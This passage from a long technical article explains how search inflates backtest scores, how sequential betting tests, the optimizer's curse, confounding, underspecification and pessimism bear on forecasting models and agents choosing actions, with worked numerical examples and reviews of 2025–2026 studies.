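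The researchers tested the protocol on 24 combinations of calendar rules and groups of assets, such as buying shares at the turn of the month, using market data from 2015 to 2026. To create runs in which no rule had an edge, they randomly chose, for each day, whether to reverse the sign of all that day's returns. This preserves the size of the price moves and the similarities between rules. An ordinary 5% test, repeated every session after the first 63, promoted at least one rule in 94.5% of 3,000 such runs, while PROMOTE did not promote a rule in any of them.

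That perfect record partly reflects how conservative the test was. Trading costs made the average rule in these runs lose money, and even a threshold of 20 for every rule, without splitting the budget, produced a false promotion in only 0.7% of runs. PROMOTE's threshold was much higher, at 480. To measure how long a rule with real skill would take to pass, the researchers gave one rule an artificial edge.

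| Added return per year, before costs | Share of runs that promoted the rule | Median sessions until promotion |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 0% | none promoted |
| 9.6% | 7.7% | 2,568 |
| 14.4% | 70.1% | 2,327 |
| 19.2% | 99.3% | 1,743 |
| 28.8% | 100% | 1,049 |

At about 252 trading sessions a year, a rule with an extra 14.4% a year typically needed more than nine years to pass, and three in ten such rules did not pass in the eleven years available. A version of the test that checked only once, at the end, had almost the same power (67.1%). Continuous monitoring therefore did not reduce power, and it brought the typical decision forward by about two years. The repeated ordinary test found the same edge after a median of 125 sessions, but it also picked out that rule in 23% of the runs where the researchers had added no edge.

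A separate experiment tested whether adaptive search could defeat the protocol. An agent watched 32 streams of random gains and losses and registered a stream when it had at least 42 gains in the last 64 sessions. It registered about ten streams per run, all chosen for their past luck. PROMOTE made a false promotion in 1.77% of 3,000 runs, compared with 18.4% when every stream had the full 5% budget and 93% with repeated ordinary tests. Three other ways of dividing the budget gave rates between 1.2% and 2.4%. This is good evidence that the budget works as proved, although the simulated streams were far simpler than markets.

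On the actual returns, PROMOTE promoted none of the 24 rules, and the highest wealth was 1.93. In 2016, repeated ordinary tests promoted a rule about January returns, which lost 0.9% a year over the whole period. But only two of the 24 rules made money on average, and the better one earned less than 0.1% a year, so the replay cannot show whether PROMOTE would accept a rule that works. The replay also used past data, so it tests the protocol's arithmetic rather than how any rule will perform in the future.

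### How long the evidence takes

In the earlier example, the best of 1,000 candidates scored 63% on the backtest but had an expected true accuracy of 53%. To confirm an accuracy of 53% with an ordinary test that the designers run once, they need

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{0.53\times 0.47}}{0.03}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}700$$

fresh questions. The number 1.645 sets the chance of passing a coin-flipper at 5%, and 0.842 sets the chance of passing the real candidate at 80%. For an accuracy of 51.5%, half the advantage, the designers need about 6,900.

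The betting test takes a less predictable amount of time. With the best stakes, half of all candidates with 53% accuracy pass within about 1,300 questions, and 80% pass within about 2,400. If 200 suitable questions resolve each year, those totals take about six and a half years and twelve years to reach.

After eleven years, a trading strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 has a t-ratio of 2 on average, but about half of such strategies would fall short because of bad luck. It takes about 22 years for such a strategy to have an 80% chance of reaching 2. A betting test of one such strategy takes about 17 years on average, or 55 if the strategy has a thousandth of the budget.

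More frequent outcomes shorten the wait for evidence. Gencay notes that a firm making thousands of trades a day can gather enough in months. But questions that resolve quickly may not resemble the ones that matter. A model that predicts tomorrow's deliveries well may still predict next year's demand poorly.

### What fresh data can miss

The world may change during such a long test, and a language model frozen for years goes out of date. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) reports that accuracy often declines as questions move further past the training period. If the designers retrain the model, they have a new candidate that has not yet been tested on later events.

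A candidate can also have a real edge when it is promoted and lose it later. Suppose it has 60% accuracy for 200 questions, reaches a wealth of 56, and then does no better than chance. PROMOTE's definition of a false promotion doesn't include this case, because it covers only candidates that never had an edge. With stakes of 20%, the wealth would take about another 200 questions to fall back to 1, and the candidate would stay promoted throughout. Benhamou and colleagues accept this limit. They describe a promotion as evidence about the past and want a separate check before anyone trades on it.

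They propose letting promotions expire. To renew one, the candidate must start again from a wealth of 1 and pass on new outcomes, using a further part of its share. Under one schedule they suggest, a single candidate would need a wealth of 33 the first time, 132 the second and 296 the third. At 60% accuracy, reaching these levels takes about 170, 240 and 280 questions on average. Renewal limits how long an outdated model stays in use, but it works only if the world changes more slowly than the evidence accumulates.

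Rare disasters cause the opposite difficulty, because a longer test gives them more chance to occur. A crisis with a 2% chance each year has an 80% chance of not occurring in an eleven-year test. If it doesn't occur, a model that ignores the possibility will look at least as good as one that allows for it. Correcting for luck can't fix this, because the test then contains no information about how the models handle a crisis.

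Even if a disaster occurs, PROMOTE may understate it. The protocol caps each day's score at 1 in either direction, which keeps the bets valid. Suppose a strategy gains 0.1 on 99 days out of 100 and loses 20 on the other. It loses about 0.10 a day on average, but after capping it appears to gain 0.09, so it would eventually pass. The cap applied to only 0.19% of scores in the historical data, but a strategy with hidden risks would suffer its largest losses on those days. Benhamou and colleagues therefore store the uncapped return beside every score.

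### Live tests of AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans on ordinary questions about future events, and the best evidence comes from live tests. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) made an earlier claim of this kind on weaker evidence. It reported matching expert forecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that normally asks about events that have not yet happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that this result came from two rounds of questions whose answers were already known. The live part of the evaluation had only 64 questions, too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from that of market prices.

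In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported live results in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Several AI systems had scores that were statistically indistinguishable from theirs, and a system by the company Cassi AI ranked above them on questions from prediction markets. But the superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, and Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving AI systems with an old measure of human ability. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasting services, but the Institute also lists this as a weakness and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

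*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) used the same benchmark to test whether any forecaster beat the market price that forecasters could see. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the price. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters did significantly better before correcting for the number of forecasters, about as many as luck alone should produce, and neither did after the correction. Dominus argues that these two deserve uncorrected tests because other people had already singled them out. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the Institute singled out because of its high score on some of the same questions.

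The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem in its tournaments. It picks the ten best AI systems using one set of questions, then compares them as a team with ten professional forecasters on a different set. In spring 2026, the AI team was 1.25 points per question behind on 99 questions, with a 95% interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. A year earlier, it had been 20 points behind. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points for the following season, far too small to distinguish from zero. The improvement since 2025 is clear, but these tests are not precise enough to show which side is now slightly better.

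Telling the leading AI systems apart is harder still. *WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) asked six language models to predict all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup before kickoff. On average, they picked the right outcome 63.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for always picking the bookmaker's favourite. Claude led overall, but when the researchers repeatedly resampled the matches, it came first only 53.6% of the time. GPT had the second-highest score on the matches, and if the gap in points per match stayed the same, it would take about eleven World Cups for the difference between Claude and GPT to reach two standard errors.

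These tests mostly score forecasts of what will happen, but an agent choosing an action needs to know what would happen if it took that action. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges and gives the example of how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. We can score a conditional forecast by waiting for the outcome only if its condition comes true.

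## How an inflated backtest changes the agent's choice of action

When an agent only has to pick one of many candidates, inflation doesn't change which one it should pick, as long as all were scored on the same test and the agent has no other reason to prefer some of them. Shrinkage pulls every score towards the average by the same factor, so their order stays the same. In the earlier search of 1,000 candidates, the winner scored 63% and had an expected true accuracy of only 53%, but every other candidate's expected accuracy was lower.

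*The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) makes the same point about decision trees. Someone learns which of several situations they are in, then chooses between two options whose values they have only estimated. Taking the option with the higher estimate may be the best they can do. But if they average those higher estimates to value the whole plan, they will overvalue it. This does harm when they use that value for a further decision, such as whether to start the plan.

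### From a lucky score to a bad decision

The agent chooses actions using the model's probabilities, not its score, but a lucky score can affect those probabilities. The agent may treat the model's past accuracy as its chance of being right next time. The search can also make the model itself overconfident. Suppose a coin-flipping model gets 61% of the 200 questions right. Its log score on those questions is best, at −0.96 per question, if it assigns 61% confidence to each answer. A search that tries several confidence levels will therefore end up near 61%. On new questions, the same confidence should score −1.04, so the agent would do better by assuming 50% every time.

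An inflated backtest can lead the agent to act when it should do nothing. Suppose a company gains $100 when it acts on a correct prediction and loses $130 when it acts on a wrong one. Acting is profitable on average only if the model is right more than 130/230, or 56.5%, of the time. At the winner's measured accuracy of 63%, the company expects to gain $15 per prediction. If the model's true accuracy is 53%, the company should instead expect to lose $8 per prediction, and the agent should do nothing even though it has picked the best available model. Search inflates the estimated value of acting but not the value of doing nothing, which is exactly zero, so the inflation does not cancel out when the agent compares the two.

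When acting is right, the agent may still stake too much. As in the betting test for fresh data, the best stake at even odds is a fraction $2p-1$ of what the agent has, where $p$ is the chance of winning. Gamblers call this the Kelly fraction. The best of 1,000 coin-flippers should score 61.5% before rounding, so an agent that believes the score stakes 23% each time. After 100 bets it will typically have won 50 and lost 50, which multiplies its money by

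$$(1.23 \times 0.77)^{50} \approx 0.07$$

About 7% of the starting money is left. Each bet was fair, so the average over many such agents is still 100%, but the 14% of agents that finish ahead hold about nine tenths of the total.

Real skill does not prevent such losses if the stakes are too large:

| Accuracy the agent believes | True accuracy | Stake | Typical money left after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
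| 61.5% | 50% | 23% | 7% |
| 63% | 53% | 26% | 15% |
| 53% | 53% | 6% | 120% |

To see where the losses begin, write $e = 2p-1$ for the agent's true edge and $\hat e$ for the edge it believes it has. For small stakes, the logarithm of its money grows by about $fe - f^2/2$ per bet, where $f$ is the stake. An agent that stakes $f = \hat e$ therefore has a growth rate of about

$$\hat e\left(e - \frac{\hat e}{2}\right)$$

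The agent loses money over time when it believes its edge is more than twice what it really is. If the average candidate is no better than chance, this happens when more than half of the winner's measured lead is luck. In the search above, luck made up 76% of the lead. Even staking half the Kelly fraction, 13%, would slowly lose money, because any stake above about 12% loses money when the true accuracy is 53%.

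### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the action with the highest estimated value produces the same inflation as choosing the model with the highest score. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. Suppose an analyst estimates the value of several options, and each estimate $V_i$ is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true value $\mu_i$ on average. The option with the highest estimate will still tend to be worth less than its estimate.

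Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $j$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*} \;\ge\; V_{i^*} - \mu_j \;\ge\; V_j - \mu_j$$

The first step holds because no option is worth more than $j$, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than $i^*$. The quantity on the right averages zero, so the overestimate on the left averages at least zero. The proof does not require the errors to be normal, equal or independent.

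With three equally good options and independent normal errors, the expected overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with true values of $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, but an error in their simulation understated the curse. The table gives the figures from their 2007 correction, in units of the standard deviation of the estimates.

| Gap $\Delta$ between true values | Expected overestimate | Chance of choosing the best option |
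|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of 1. The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good, which is also when it makes no difference which one the agent picks. So the size of the disappointment is a poor guide to how much harm the choice did.

Errors that affect all options equally cause less disappointment. In Smith and Winkler's example, several plans for developing one oil field may all rely on the same estimate of how much oil it contains. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the winning estimate is half a unit too high on average. That average is zero if the errors are always the same and a full unit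 if they are always opposite. A world model that is equally wrong about every action can still rank the actions correctly, though it may mislead the agent about whether to act at all.

Unequal noise causes worse choices as well as disappointment. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is correctly labelled as holding 50 coins. The other nine hold 45 each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest shows 60. Anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets five fewer coins than the correctly labelled box holds. In the same way, an agent that compares raw backtest scores will favour candidates that answered fewer questions, whose scores are noisier.

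### The Bayesian reply and its prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a distribution of how much the options were likely to be worth before anyone analysed them. The agent then ranks the options by their posterior means, the expected true values given all the estimates. If the prior is right, the expected disappointment is zero, because the posterior means already account for every estimate that the choice depends on.

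With normal distributions, this is the same shrinkage that corrects a backtest score. Vaeth (2025) proves that less precise evidence leaves the posterior mean closer to the prior mean for a wide class of distributions. The proof assumes a symmetric, log-concave prior, which rules out heavy tails, so it does not cover a search in which one candidate in a thousand is far better than the rest.

The boxes show how much the answer can depend on the prior. The nine unreliable labels average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5, while the dice alone would produce 66.5. Only about 7% of the variation therefore seems to come from real differences in the boxes' contents, and shrinkage lowers the estimate for the top box from 60 to 49.4, just below the reliable 50. But nine labels give a very rough estimate of variance. If the true contents had a standard deviation of 6 coins, the estimate for the top box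 would be 52.6, and the agent should take that box.

Ben-Haim asks where these distributions would come from. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) also points out that the guarantee fails if the agent's prior differs from the true one. As a partial remedy, it suggests a hierarchical prior, in which the spread of true values is estimated from the data.

In a large search, the agent can estimate the spread of true accuracies well from the spread of scores. Among 1,000 independent candidates on the 200 questions, the variance of the scores should be about 16.5, of which noise accounts for 12.5. The remaining 4 estimates the variance of true accuracies to within about 1.5, so the agent can tell that their standard deviation is roughly 2 points. If it assumed 4 points, it would put the winner's accuracy at 57% instead of 53%, and in the company example it would still act and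 stake too much.

Some methods depend less on the prior. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) describes one that allows the amount of shrinkage to vary between experiments. The paper reports less bias than existing methods in simulations and in evaluations at Meta, even when the data substantially violated the method's assumptions. The method still needs a measured result for each option, which an agent does not have for actions that nobody has tried.

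### Actions that nobody has tried

After choosing a model, the agent selects again when it uses the model to choose an action. Suppose the agent knows from experience that a familiar action is worth 1. Another 100 untried actions are each worth 0, and the model's estimates of their values have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 100 estimates should be about 2.5, so the agent chooses that action over the familiar one.

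This agent chooses worse when it considers more untried actions. It makes the mistake 16% of the time with one untried action, 82% with ten, and almost always with 100. Even if the familiar action were worth 2, the agent would abandon it about 90% of the time with 100 alternatives.

The harm depends on whether the agent can recover from a bad choice. About 16 of the 100 actions should look better than the familiar one, which has a value of 1. If trying an action reveals its true value and does no lasting damage, the agent will try those actions and then return to the familiar one. If one of them causes irreversible harm, the agent may never be able to return.

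Correcting the model's backtest score does not prevent this. Suppose the familiar action is to send deliveries by road and the untried actions are 100 rail routes. A correction might lower the model's score from 63% to 53%, but that score only summarises its predictions about road deliveries. The rail predictions stay the same, and so does the agent's ranking of the routes. Multiplying every estimate by 0.24 would not help either, since the agent would then value the familiar action at 0.24 and the best rail route at 0.6. Even a model that the designers fixed before any search, with an uninflated score on fresh road deliveries, could mislead the agent just as badly.

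The agent needs to discount untried actions separately, by an amount that depends on how much their true values vary. If those values are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best-looking action would have a posterior mean of about 0.56, and the agent should keep the familiar one. If the standard deviation is 1, the posterior mean would be about 1.8, and the agent should switch. The two choices are about equally good at a standard deviation of 0.7. A backtest without rail deliveries measures neither this spread nor the model's errors, though disagreement among several models may roughly indicate the errors.

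### Accurate predictions that give bad advice

A model can predict the record accurately and still recommend the wrong action, even when the record contains every action. Suppose all 200 past events are deliveries, and dispatchers gave most of the difficult ones to a courier and most of the easy ones to the company's own vans.

| Carrier | Easy deliveries on time | Difficult deliveries on time | All deliveries on time |
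|---|---|---|---|
| Vans | 81 of 90 (90%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 86 of 100 |
| Courier | 19 of 20 (95%) | 56 of 80 (70%) | 75 of 100 |

The courier did better on both kinds of delivery. But a model given only the carrier for each delivery will predict an 86% chance of being on time for the vans and 75% for the courier. Those probabilities match the record, and they would also match new data as long as the dispatchers kept assigning deliveries the same way. An agent that acts on them would send everything by van and expect 86% to arrive on time. The actual on-time share would fall from 80.5% to 72%, whereas sending everything by courier would raise it to about 84%.

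Statisticians call this confounding, because difficulty affects both the choice of carrier and the outcome. A larger backtest would only make the agent more certain of the wrong answer. The designers could avoid the error by including difficulty in the model or assigning some deliveries at random.

People can also change their behaviour in response to the agent's policy. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who raised it in 1976. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, summarise it as a warning that a policy based on an estimated model can fail once people adapt to it. In a standard example, past data show lower unemployment when inflation is unexpectedly high. If a central bank raises inflation to create jobs, firms and workers come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, so the extra jobs do not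 last. The model has to represent how people form their expectations, so more detail about the old record would not be enough. Similarly, a trading strategy's profits can shrink when other investors copy it.

In model-based reinforcement learning, training a model to predict well but using it to choose actions is called objective mismatch. Min, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* why the two goals can conflict. Much of what happens next is the same whichever plausible action the agent takes, so a model can predict it well and still get the differences between actions wrong. In recorded data, recent motion may also predict the next action, which makes it harder to learn what the action itself does.

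In an extreme case, a model was trained without the part of training that keeps its internal descriptions of different situations apart. The descriptions became nearly identical, which made them very easy to predict. Prediction error fell by a factor of about 10,000, while success fell on every task. This collapse improves a score only if the score is based on the model's own descriptions, so a backtest on outside events, such as late deliveries, would not reward it.

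### How a 1% error can reverse a ranking

Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that a model can have low prediction error and still rank policies in the wrong order. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and its value $J$ is the total reward it should earn, with later rewards counting for less. Let $T$ be the real environment and $T'$ the model. The two are exploitable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

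$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

An agent that chooses between these two policies with the model will pick the worse one.

The proof includes an example with two states. The agent earns 1 per step in the good state and nothing in the bad state, which it can never leave. In reality, action A always keeps the agent in the good state, while action B has a small chance of sending it to the bad one. The model swaps the effects of the two actions. If that chance is 1%, each of the model's one-step probabilities is off by at most one percentage point. But for an agent that plans about 100 steps ahead, always taking A is worth 100 and always taking B is worth about 50. The model reverses these values, so the agent takes B and loses about half the reward it could have earned.

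In a backtest on 200 separate steps from the good state, half with each action, this model's accuracy would average 99.5%. The record would have a 37% chance of containing no accident. If it did contain one, the log score would reveal the model's error, because the model gave that outcome a probability of zero, but accuracy would barely change.

Planning less far ahead limits the damage. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in the model's one-step probabilities over all states and actions, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that the model and reality cannot disagree about two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ each if the agent's effective planning horizon is at most

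$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$, a 1% error limits planning to 11 steps and a 0.01% error limits it to 101, so planning about ten times as far ahead requires a model 100 times as accurate. A backtest cannot measure $\delta$, because the largest error may occur for an action that the record does not contain.

They also prove that some reversal is almost unavoidable when the agent can vary its action probabilities freely, even within a small range. Unless all policies have the same value, a model either ranks every policy exactly as reality does or reverses at least one pair. A model that treats some unequal policies as equal must therefore also reverse a pair.

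The proof compares the small policy changes that improve performance in the model with those that improve it in reality. If the directions of fastest improvement ever differ, some small change makes the policy better in one and worse in the other. If they never differ, the model and reality rank all policies identically. The result holds even among near-optimal policies, but the two policies ranked in the wrong order may differ by a trivial amount, so the proof doesn't establish that ranking errors do much harm. It also covers only environments with finitely many states and actions.

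### What happened when agents planned with imperfect models

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, measured the harm from prediction errors in a small simulated world where the agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Each state consisted of twelve numbers, six relevant to the task and six irrelevant. They added noise to the predictions of one group or the other and used the same planner, the program that searches for good actions, with every model.

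Two models had almost the same total prediction error, 0.151 and 0.152. The planner reached the goal in 97% of episodes with the model that had noise only in the distractions, and in 37% with the model that had most of its error in the numbers that mattered. The gap was this large partly because the experiment was designed so that the planner never used the distractions. Which errors matter also depends on the task. When a previously irrelevant colour determined which of two cells was the goal and which was a hazard, the planner succeeded 82% of the time with a model whose total error was 0.310 and 97% of the time with one whose error was 0.333.

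The models that learned from data are closer to an ordinary backtest. Five of them each learned from 20,000 recorded steps, and they differed in which errors their training penalised most.

| Emphasis in training | Total prediction error | Planning success |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant numbers only | 0.102 | 4% |
| More weight on relevant numbers | 0.111 | 35% |
| More weight on key and door events | 0.128 | 79% |
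| Equal weight on everything | 0.145 | 75% |
| Less weight on relevant numbers | 0.168 | 40% |

Choosing the model with the lowest error would have produced by far the worst agent. The same model also had the lowest error on the relevant numbers alone. It had not learned to predict the distractions, and because each prediction feeds into the next, its simulated futures drifted away from anything in its training data.

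Another model learned from random actions, which rarely picked up the key, so it did not learn what happens when the agent picks it up. Planning with this model never succeeded, although its total error was similar to that of models that succeeded 97% of the time. An average can hide an error about a rare event on which the decision depends, as a backtest can when its data do not include a crisis. Wang and colleagues also measured error on recorded actions rather than those the planner chose, so the scores could miss errors that appeared only during planning.

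Min and colleagues tested larger models from four families on four simulated control tasks. They ran 300 action sequences from each starting state and split the model's error into the error in the average outcome over all 300 sequences and the error in how outcomes differed between sequences. The error in the average was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. The researchers then used the true outcomes to correct one type of error at a time. In six of those 14 combinations, correcting the differences improved the choice of actions more than correcting the average did, even though it left more total error.

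The remaining combinations were inconclusive on at least one comparison. In a separate study of another model, correcting the average worked better on two tasks. An error common to all actions can change their ranking if the agent judges them by squared distance from a goal, because the shift brings some outcomes closer to the goal than others. Training models to get the differences right also produced no confirmed improvement in planning. These results show that the largest prediction error is not always the most harmful, but they do not provide a reliable way to identify the most harmful error.

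Bad decisions can also come from the planner. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) kept three published world models fixed and changed only how the planner searched. The usual planner chose every small movement separately, while the new one held each movement for as many steps as the model processes at once. Failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, so at least 55% of the original failures were avoidable without improving the models (95% lower confidence limit: 38%).

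Some of those avoidable failures may still have involved model errors, because Yin and colleagues count a plan that the model scores too highly as a planning failure if another planner could have avoided it. Their change caused one significant loss, when they applied it to a planner that acts on a single sampled plan. There, 35% of planned movements fell outside the range of the training data, compared with 0.7% under the usual type of planner.

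## Choosing actions when many models fit the past

Several world models can have the same backtest score and still disagree about what an untried action would do. This problem is called underspecification. The record and the score do not determine which model the search should return, and correcting the scores for luck does not break the tie. The agent therefore needs a way to choose an action without knowing which model is right.

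### Equal scores, different predictions

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the problem in several kinds of machine learning. In one test they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the network's starting weights. On ordinary test photographs, the copies' average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on altered ones.

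The simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person infects others and $D$ is the number of days that person stays infectious. We can estimate the growth rate from early case counts, but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately. A growth rate of 0.1 a day could mean that people are infectious for 2 days with $\beta = 0.6$, or for 20 days with $\beta = 0.15$. Both models fit the early counts, but the 2-day model predicts that 1.5% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the 20-day model predicts 30%. Halving contacts would halve $\beta$, so infections would shrink in the 2-day model but keep growing slowly in the 20-day model.

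Newer systems have the same problem. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model six times with different seeds. On held-out recordings like those used in training, the copies' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the copy that did best on the held-out recordings did worst on Common Voice. Training on more speech from more varied sources reduced the seed's effect on error gaps between demographic groups but did not remove it.

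Larger models may be less affected. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger language models trained with different seeds became more alike late in training, while smaller ones did not. The models agreed less on rare words than on common ones.

Models with similar scores can also make the same predictions in most cases. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 models that predict whether people leaving Catalan prisons will reoffend. On average, two models made the same prediction for 91% of people, even though they weighted the same facts quite differently. Most disagreements involved borderline cases. But the test covered people from the same prison system, so it does not show whether the models would agree on a kind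 of case missing from the record.

### How more search reveals more disagreement

Suppose a program predicts road deliveries well, and the search adds a line giving the chance, as a whole percentage from 0 to 100, that a rail delivery arrives on time. If the record has no rail deliveries, all 101 versions of the program get the same score. A search that returns only one program leaves out the other 100. A stronger search can write and test them all, and each further line about an untried action multiplies the number of tied programs.

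Deliberately searching for different models can reveal more of them. The method in *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) looks for accurate models that differ as much as possible from those already found. On a breast cancer dataset, it found three models that relied on entirely different genes than the models from ten ordinary training runs did. Simply adding more models may reveal less. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), small sets of models showed nearly as much disagreement as a set of about 2 million, as long as the researchers varied both the data and the model settings.

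When the record contains similar cases, designers can use the outcomes of those cases to settle disagreements between models. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) uses validation data to correct models that are biased near a new case, where a Rashomon set is a group of models with nearly the same accuracy. Its methods reduced disagreement and kept accuracy competitive. However, the designers cannot make such corrections for rail until someone has sent a delivery by rail.

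### Three models and one new action

Suppose all 200 questions ask whether a road delivery arrived on time, and 160 did. Models A, B and C each give every road delivery an 80% chance, so all three have a log score of −0.72. For rail, which nobody has tried, A predicts that 95% of deliveries will arrive on time, B 90% and C 60%. The agent wants as many deliveries as possible to arrive on time.

| Rule | Choice | What would change the choice |
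|---|---|---|
| Trust the top scorer | Rail if A or B wins the tie, road if C does | A different way of breaking the tie |
| Average by posterior weight | Rail, at 82% with equal weights | Giving C more than 38% of the weight |
| Take the worst case | Road | Removing C from the set |
| Stay close to recorded actions | Road | Adding rail deliveries to the record |

The posterior weight of a model $\tau$ is proportional to its prior weight multiplied by the probability it gave to the record $D$:

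$$w(\tau \mid D) \propto w(\tau)\,P_\tau(D)$$

A, B and C gave the record the same probability, so the backtest leaves their relative weights unchanged. The average therefore depends entirely on the prior whenever the models disagree only about rail.

Averaging protects against luck on the recorded questions. Suppose 1,000 models answer by coin flip, each with 60% confidence in every answer, and the best gets 123 of 200 right. The designers give half the prior weight to a model that always says 50% and divide the rest equally among the coin-flippers. The best coin-flipper assigned the recorded outcomes about 190 times the probability that the 50% model did, but it started with a thousandth of that model's weight, so it ends up with only about 9% of the total weight.

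If the set contains the true model with prior weight $w$, the average's total log score can fall short of that model's by at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits. For 1,000 equally weighted models, that is about 10 bits, however many questions follow. But this limit covers only forecasts that the agent can compare with outcomes, which excludes a forecast about a rail delivery that nobody sends.

A different weakness of taking the worst case over every tied model is that the agent would become more cautious just because the search had found more models. If the models' predictions for rail average 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the lowest of three should be about 72%, and the lowest of 1,000 about 48%.

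The worst case also depends on which error matters most. Singh and Castillo gave each prisoner the lowest risk that any of their models predicted, to avoid wrongly labelling people as likely to reoffend. This wrongly flagged 28% of those who did not reoffend, down from 43% with their standard models, but missed 31% of those who did, up from 17%. A rule meant to protect the public would use the highest predicted risk instead.

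### Pessimism and staying close to the record

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed record, with no chance to try new actions during training. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, subtract a penalty from the estimated value of each action. Let $\mu(a)$ be the true value of action $a$, $\hat\mu(a)$ its estimate, and $\Gamma(a)$ a margin that covers the error for all actions at once with high probability. The agent chooses the action $\hat a$ with the largest $\hat\mu(a) - \Gamma(a)$. If $a^*$ is truly best, then

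$$\mu(\hat a) \ge \hat\mu(\hat a) - \Gamma(\hat a) \ge \hat\mu(a^*) - \Gamma(a^*) \ge \mu(a^*) - 2\Gamma(a^*)$$

The first and last steps hold because each estimate is within its margin of the true value, and the middle step holds because the agent chose $\hat a$. The chosen action is therefore worse than the best action by at most twice the best action's margin, however poorly the record covers the other actions. When the agent takes several steps, its loss is at most twice the expected sum of the margins for the actions the best policy would take.

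In the earlier example, an agent abandoned a familiar action worth 1 for one of 100 worthless ones. The penalty can prevent this if the record has some results for every action. Suppose it has 100 results for the familiar action and one for each of the others, and every result has a standard deviation of 1. With about 95% probability, all 101 estimates fall within 3.5 standard errors of the true values. Subtracting 3.5 standard errors from each estimate leaves about 0.65 for the familiar action and about −1 for the best of the others, so the agent chooses correctly.

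The record provides no estimate for rail. Unless the designers have other information about rail, its margin must cover every possible value, so the pessimistic agent will stay with road.

Jin and colleagues also review methods that directly keep the new policy close to the recorded one. In a single decision where outcomes range from 0 to 1, an agent that follows the recorded policy 95% of the time can expect to do at most 0.05 worse than that policy. This holds even if the agent's model is wrong, as long as the world stays the same, but following the recorded policy that often also limits any expected improvement to 0.05.

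The agent must also copy how the old decisions depended on circumstances. In the earlier courier example, the dispatchers considered difficulty when choosing a carrier, so assigning half the deliveries to each carrier at random would lower the on-time share from 80.5% to about 78%. In an epidemic, if the record contains no interventions, staying close to it would mean letting the infection spread.

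### Worst cases among plausible models

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, consider the worst case only among plausible models. Their agent takes the models with the highest posterior weights until together they hold more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total. If $V_\tau^\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under model $\tau$, the agent follows

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\tau \in M^\beta} V_\tau^\pi$$

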